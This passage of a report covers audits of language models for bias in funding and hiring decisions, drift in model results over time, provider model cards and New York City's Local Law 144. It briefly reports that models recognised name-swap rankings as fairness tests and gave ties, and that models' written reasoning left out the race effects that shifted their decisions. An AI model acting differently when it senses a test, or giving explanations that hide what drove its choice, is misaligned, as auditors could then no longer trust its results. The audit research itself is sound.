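Facchini compared models that invest different amounts by using an effect size, d, which is the gap between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation. The study of Chicago fares used the same measure.

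Founders from the famous universities got more money in all 16 tests of the language-learning start-up, with d between 0.17 and 0.88. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 invested about €121,000 on average and gave these founders €16,950 more than the others (d = 0.47). Women also got more than men in all 16 tests, with d between 0.07 and 0.54. Across all six start-ups, the university effect was statistically clear in 33 of 36 combinations of model and start-up, and the three exceptions all involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

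University prestige is not a protected trait, and an investor may have good reasons to value it. Facchini chose it because the effect was large enough for changes to stand out from random variation. The study is therefore better evidence about how long an audit result lasts than about discrimination. Its findings on origin are less certain, because each group had only six names and nobody checked whether readers would associate them with the intended origins.

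### The same model name a year later

By September 2026, only GPT-4.1 was still available under its 2025 name. That name included a date, which marks a version meant to stay fixed. Facchini's prompts were identical in both years. The table shows some of the effect sizes. A positive number means the first group got more.

| Groups compared | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and less famous universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
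| Women and men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French and White American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma and White American names | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Universities in China and the US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Universities in Britain and the US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Facchini measured nine effects. Taken together, they changed over the year by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). However, the 5,400 calls used each name 150 times, and repeating a name reveals little about how the model treats other names. When Facchini allowed for this and for the number of comparisons, none of the nine changes was significant on its own, so the study cannot establish which effects changed.

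The cause is also unknown. The 2025 records do not show which model answered, so OpenAI could have changed how it ran GPT-4.1 or served a different model under that name. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. Jigsaw caused a similar problem for researchers by updating Perspective without version numbers.

GPT-4.1 showed almost the same university effect in September and October 2026, but Claude Fable 5.1's effect rose from d = 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, and its gap in euros nearly doubled, from about €37,000 to €71,000. Facchini's settings and the model name in the responses were the same both times. Anthropic may have changed something, or the model's results may vary this much. Facchini repeated each test only once, which isn't enough to tell which. If such swings are normal, even thousands of calls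 made on one day don't reliably predict how a model will behave the next month.

### What the newer models inherited

Facchini also compared each of the four original models with its provider's newer one.

| Models | University gap in euros, older model | Newer model | d, older model | d, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 12,966 | 24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | 32,141 | 21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
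| DeepSeek V3.1 and V4 Pro | 31,421 | 75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Large 2411 and 2512 | 24,084 | 19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Every newer model still favoured the famous universities, but the overall pattern of effects differed significantly between the older and newer models in all four pairs. Only DeepSeek's change in the university gap remained significant after correction for all the comparisons. Facchini tested both models on the same day only for the OpenAI pair. The other comparisons span a year, so they may include changes in how the providers ran their models.

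For Mistral, the effect size, d, more than doubled although the gap in euros fell. This happened because d is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the amounts, which was €106,000 for the older model and only €39,000 for the newer one. An auditor who reported only d would conclude that the bias had grown.

The newer DeepSeek model showed less university bias in how much money it gave founders, but more in whether it funded them at all. The older model funded 59% of founders and the newer one 74%. Among founders who got money, the gap between universities fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the share funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. Half of the founders came from each kind of university, so these figures imply selection rates of about 62% and 56% for the older model, an impact ratio of 0.89, and about 91% and 57% for the newer one, a ratio of 0.63. If the four-fifths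 rule covered universities, the older model would pass and the newer one would fail, though an audit of the amounts alone would show a big improvement.

### How much warning customers get

By June 2026, Google and Mistral had retired two of the four models from 2025. Facchini had used DeepSeek's model through Together AI, which stopped offering it in May. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Facchini compared the notice each company gave with the notice its documentation promises for ordinary models.

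| Company | Notice promised | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | none | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | unknown for DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still available |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. Both companies made these promises in documentation that they can edit. None of the public contracts guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes to a particular model, although large customers may negotiate better terms.

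A provider can also put a different model behind an existing name. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the change in its changelog, but the responses did not show it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) describes the new model as based on the old one and better at software engineering and knowledge work. In Facchini's tests the university effect was 0.41 for the old model and 0.61 for the new one. A September audit of Gemini 3.7 Flash therefore described a model that customers could no longer reach by that name a month later.

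### Résumé tests that disagree

Racial bias can change direction from one generation of models to the next. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real US vacancies. The applicants in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. The model assessed each applicant separately and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview.

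Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, so the gap was

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points.

To test whether luck could explain this, the researchers used McNemar's test:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186.

If there were no real difference, the result would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white applicants. Seven significantly favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points, even after correction for the number of models. Most newer models also favoured women, but GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap by race or sex. The study included only one model from 2023, so it cannot show that models of that time generally favoured white applicants.

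Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even smaller gaps. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, using invented applications from *AgentFairBench* (2026). The models rated applicants, answered yes or no, or ranked four people. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. Black applicants' ratings were about 0.05 points higher than white applicants' on a five-point scale. The researchers also planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to test their method. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably detect the smallest planted gaps, so small real gaps may remain.

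Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, wrote male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and had five mostly older models estimate a salary for each. On average, the estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Some of this gap came from wording, because the researchers had described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". They then used the same wording for both sexes on 300 résumés. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when it described a senior expert.

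These studies used different models and asked them for different kinds of answers. A salary estimate can reveal a difference of 1%, while a yes-or-no answer changes only for applicants close to the model's cutoff. An employer that uses a model for both tasks would need to test each one.

### How the prompt and the task change the result

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found almost no bias when short prompts told models not to discriminate. When the prompts also included details a real employer might add, such as its name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female applicants.

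Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. When the prompt included information about Meta and allowed only a yes or no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the prompt asked for reasoning first. It returned, in a test that used an older Claude model, when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's group, so a customer cannot check for this bias by reading the model's explanations.

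In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any they found for race or sex. A product that always lists applicants alphabetically would give this advantage to those whose surnames come early in the alphabet.

A test can also be too obvious. When four applications differed only in the names, the models always ranked them equally. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also gave ties when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties do not prove that the models were masking a preference. To get useful rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran also had to vary the quality of the applications, keeping it balanced across groups.

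In another test, rewording the prompt lowered Black applicants' ratings by only 0.01 points relative to white applicants' when the researchers compared ratings of the same applications. They nearly made a serious mistake, because the effect had seemed to be 0.32 points when they compared Black and white names on different applications.

Names are also only one way to signal a group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared them with other signals, such as dialect and explicit statements. In 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, a single signal showed bias in the opposite direction from most of the others. This happened often with dialect but rarely with names, so an audit based on names may not predict how a model treats applicants who write in African American English.

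### What providers test

Providers publish their own test results in documents called system cards or model cards. Anthropic's September 2026 card has more than 200 pages, seven of them on bias. They cover tests of political even-handedness and election integrity, and results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ).

BBQ asks multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Some leave out the information needed to answer. For instance, a question might describe an older and a younger colleague trying new software and ask which of them needed help. The right answer is that nobody can tell. For these questions, the usual bias score is

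(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers that pick a person − 1).

Suppose a model answers 980 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 15 of its 20 mistakes follow a stereotype. Its score is 0.02 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.01, close to the ideal of zero, although three quarters of its mistakes follow a stereotype. Other BBQ questions supply the missing fact and test whether the model uses it.

A good score shows that a model avoids guessing when it can decline to answer, but a model screening résumés usually has to say yes or no. The questions also contain none of the company details that produced gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests. The contents list of Anthropic's card has no test in which the model chooses between job applicants. Anthropic also ran its standard safety tests, including those for bias, on Mythos 5.1, while most customers use Fable 5.1. According to the card, safety instructions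 in the prompt on Anthropic's own chat site improved how the model handled harmful requests, so a result may not hold in every product.

Customers may learn less from Google's published tests. According to Fortune (2025), Google agreed under voluntary White House commitments that its reports should discuss "societal risks such as fairness and bias". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* compares the model with an earlier one on five automated safety tests, including content safety (a change of −3.1%) and unjustified refusals (−10.4%). None of the five measures whether the model treats groups differently.

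### Keeping an audit up to date

Facchini wants every response to identify the model version that produced it, and audits to be repeated when a model changes instead of on a fixed schedule. Customers should use dated versions where they can, keep their exact prompts, and test again after a retirement notice or redirect. Laws or contracts could require providers to announce changes. The EU's AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems throughout their use, but Facchini reads it as setting no notice period for changes to the underlying model.

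Sending a version label costs providers little, but the label would have to cover filters and settings as well as the model. GPT-4.1's results changed under the same dated name, and Claude Fable 5.1's changed while the label in its responses stayed the same. Keeping old versions available is more expensive because each one needs computers to run it, and guaranteeing stability could delay an urgent safety fix.

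A vendor that screened for 20 kinds of job and used Facchini's design for each would also need 108,000 calls every time it retested after a change. Facchini gives no prices, but each reply was only one line long, so the staff who design the tests and interpret the results may cost more than the calls. More calls would not solve the shortage of names. With 36 names, a single comparison could reliably detect a change in d of 0.15 for gender but only changes of 0.26 or more for origin. To find smaller changes, an auditor would need more names and evidence that people associate them with the intended groups.

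Facchini also suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a class, since the university effect persisted from one to the next. This would work less well for race, because the gap can change between models. In Gao and colleagues' study, the gap in OpenAI's models went from 2.1 points in favour of white applicants to 0.6 points in favour of Black applicants, and then to no significant difference.

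*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends testing systems under different design choices and disclosing who supplied each part. It does not set one fairness target for every use. This approach fits the evidence on prompts, but each additional prompt or task requires another set of tests.

Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model itself. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found the direction u in which these lists differ between, for example, Black and white applicants, and then moved every list v to the midpoint b along it:

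v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually to less than 1, but it also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The change requires access to the model's internal numbers, which customers have when they download and run an open model but not when they rent one through an API. Customers who run an open model also decide when it changes, so an audit stays valid for longer. But they have to pay for the computers and do without the strongest models, which providers offer only through their own services.

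## New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. Wright and colleagues describe it in *Null Compliance* (2024) as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial systems.

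### Which employers and tools the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to jobs based at least part of the time in an office in the city, remote jobs attached to such an office, and employment agencies in the city. It covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, about people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion. The law exempts software that searches a bank of old résumés or invites people to apply, so it would not cover Facebook's delivery of job advertisements.

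The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's 2023 rule, it does so when the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

The law applies if an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in its decision and two interviews 30% each. If the employer gives all three a third of the weight, the tool is exempt because the score no longer outweighs the interviews, even though it may affect almost as many applicants. Two employers can therefore use the same model and have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging that decision.

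### What the auditor calculates

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the vendor or the employer or have a financial interest in either. The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. A vendor may commission the audit and collect the data for it, but the employer must make sure the audit is done.

If a tool selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If it scores applicants, the auditor finds their median score and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who scored above that median. The impact ratio is the group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

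The median can be a poor guide to what happens to applicants, because an employer may interview only those with the highest scores. In this invented example, 1,000 people apply and the employer interviews 100.

| | Group A (500 applicants) | Group B (500 applicants) | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 250 (50%) | 250 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Scored in the top 100 | 80 (16%) | 20 (4%) | 0.25 |

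An audit limited to the calculations required for a scoring tool would report a perfect ratio. An auditor may do more, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the audit should examine the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

The audit must normally use records of real applicants, and the auditor may not guess anyone's race or sex. If there are too few records for a statistically meaningful audit, the auditor can use test data, for which the city sets no standards. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

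Before using the tool, the employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose group is unknown. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The notice has to explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

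Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of the city's worked examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

### How pooled data can hide a failing job

An employer that contributed its own records or has never used the tool can rely on an audit that combines records from many of the vendor's customers. Under the city's guidance, these customers need not have used the tool for the same type of job. The rule sets no minimum for how much of the data must come from the employer.

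A bank that uses a tool to hire analysts could therefore publish an audit based mostly on applications for warehouse and shop jobs. The combined ratio might then hide a large gap at the bank, as pymetrics' pooled figures hid the positions that failed.

Pooling is useful because a small employer may have too few applicants in some groups to calculate a reliable ratio, and a new customer has no records. The city could have kept this benefit while requiring separate results for each type of job, or for every employer with enough applicants.

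### A search for audits at 391 employers

Wright and colleagues wanted to know what a job seeker could find. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked everything the students found, then emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed, and learned of two more audits.

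| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. The sample leans towards graduate jobs, so the rate could differ for shops or warehouses. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

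Some employers had posted the same report as others that used their vendor, which left 13 different reports. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. Most tools may produce ratios this high, or employers may have withheld worse results. People who work in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in New York took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. Pooling could also have raised some of the published ratios.

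### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

Wright and colleagues coin the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has complied with the law. They reject the conclusion that these figures show 95% of employers broke it.

Outsiders cannot tell why an employer has no visible audit. The employer may not use such software, may give it too little weight for the law to apply, or may have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look. In these cases it may have done nothing wrong. But it may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and nobody could check those claims.

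The number of employers that should have published an audit is therefore unknown, so nobody can calculate a rate of non-compliance. An investigator with legal powers could ask each employer what software it uses and how much weight it gives the results.

### The state's review of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025 its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said it had received few complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach".

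The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026). One reason may be that complaints did not get through. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

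The department had also examined 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which concerned the auditor's independence or the data. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the 32 companies came from published lists of employers that had posted audits, so the department had checked companies that were visibly trying to comply and not those that had published nothing.

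The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for any. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to record complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it refused to investigate why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or commit to investigating all 17 potential violations.

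Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the comptroller's review concluded that it could. The law's text at least partly supports the comptroller's view, since it lets the city's lawyers take any violation to court and does not mention complaints.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff, and that algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

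### Arguments for and against the law

Supporters value the law for making employers measure something they could previously ignore. Data & Society, a research institute, says in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the law requires employers to account for how their systems treat "the actual population of job seekers", which laboratory tests with invented résumés cannot do. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think it can make a vendor's customers stop and discuss what their tools do and whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. They add that dropping the tools would reduce bias from algorithms but not necessarily discrimination, because nobody measures the bias of the people who make the decisions instead.

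Critics most often object that employers can exempt themselves. "You can sort of unilaterally opt out of it," the employment lawyer Reid Skibell told Law360. Employers have a reason to opt out, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue. The city's fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 a day after that, or about $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case can cost much more. They cite a 2023 settlement with the tutoring company iTutorGroup for $365,000, which is less than a year of maximum fines, but an employer is unlikely to pay the maximum if the city rarely checks.

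The law also does not require audits to test for bias by age or disability. Federal officials had accused iTutorGroup of using software that automatically rejected older applicants, and an audit under Local Law 144 would not have tested for that. It also would not have covered Derek Mobley's claims of age and disability discrimination, two of his three claims against Workday.

The audit also does not test validity, or whether the score measures anything relevant to the job, so a tool that gave everyone random scores would pass. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English.

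Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer claims to give it, and require employers to send their audits to a central public register. These changes would end most of the uncertainty about who has complied. The researchers also suggest a minimum impact ratio, which is harder to justify because a screener with equal error rates across groups can still have a low ratio. A low ratio could instead trigger a test of validity.

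### Rules in the European Union and Colorado

The EU's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk and places most duties on the company that develops it. Under Article 10, the developer must examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. It may use sensitive data such as race for this purpose under strict conditions. These duties cover the training data, which New York's audits don't examine. But developers of hiring tools generally assess their own compliance, and the act doesn't require them to publish impact ratios. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires audits of very large online platforms, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

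The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Those for hiring tools will now apply from December 2027. European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on how to measure and manage bias. If the Commission endorses the final version, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the duties it covers. European equality law already applies, as the rulings on Meta's job advertisements showed.

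Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users also had to assess the systems' effects every year. The state postponed the law in 2025. In 2026 it appears to have replaced these duties with narrower ones that rely more on notices, explanations and human review than on testing for bias. The new duties are due to begin in January 2027.

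### The federal retreat

In April 2024 several federal agencies declared that existing law applied to automated systems as it did to other practices (US Department of Justice, *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection*, 2024). President Trump's 2025 order on unequal effect and the EEOC's vote on the four-fifths rule have since weakened federal enforcement. New York's auditors can continue as before because the city's rule has its own definition of the impact ratio.

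The retreat does remove a check that the city's law lacks. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it began applying civil rights law to hiring technology, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that under that law, the question for any screening method is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" An employer whose tool has an unequal effect can be made to answer that question in court, whereas Local Law 144 requires only the ratio.

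With less risk of a federal investigation, employers may become more willing to publish poor results. But rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII and use the published ratios as evidence.
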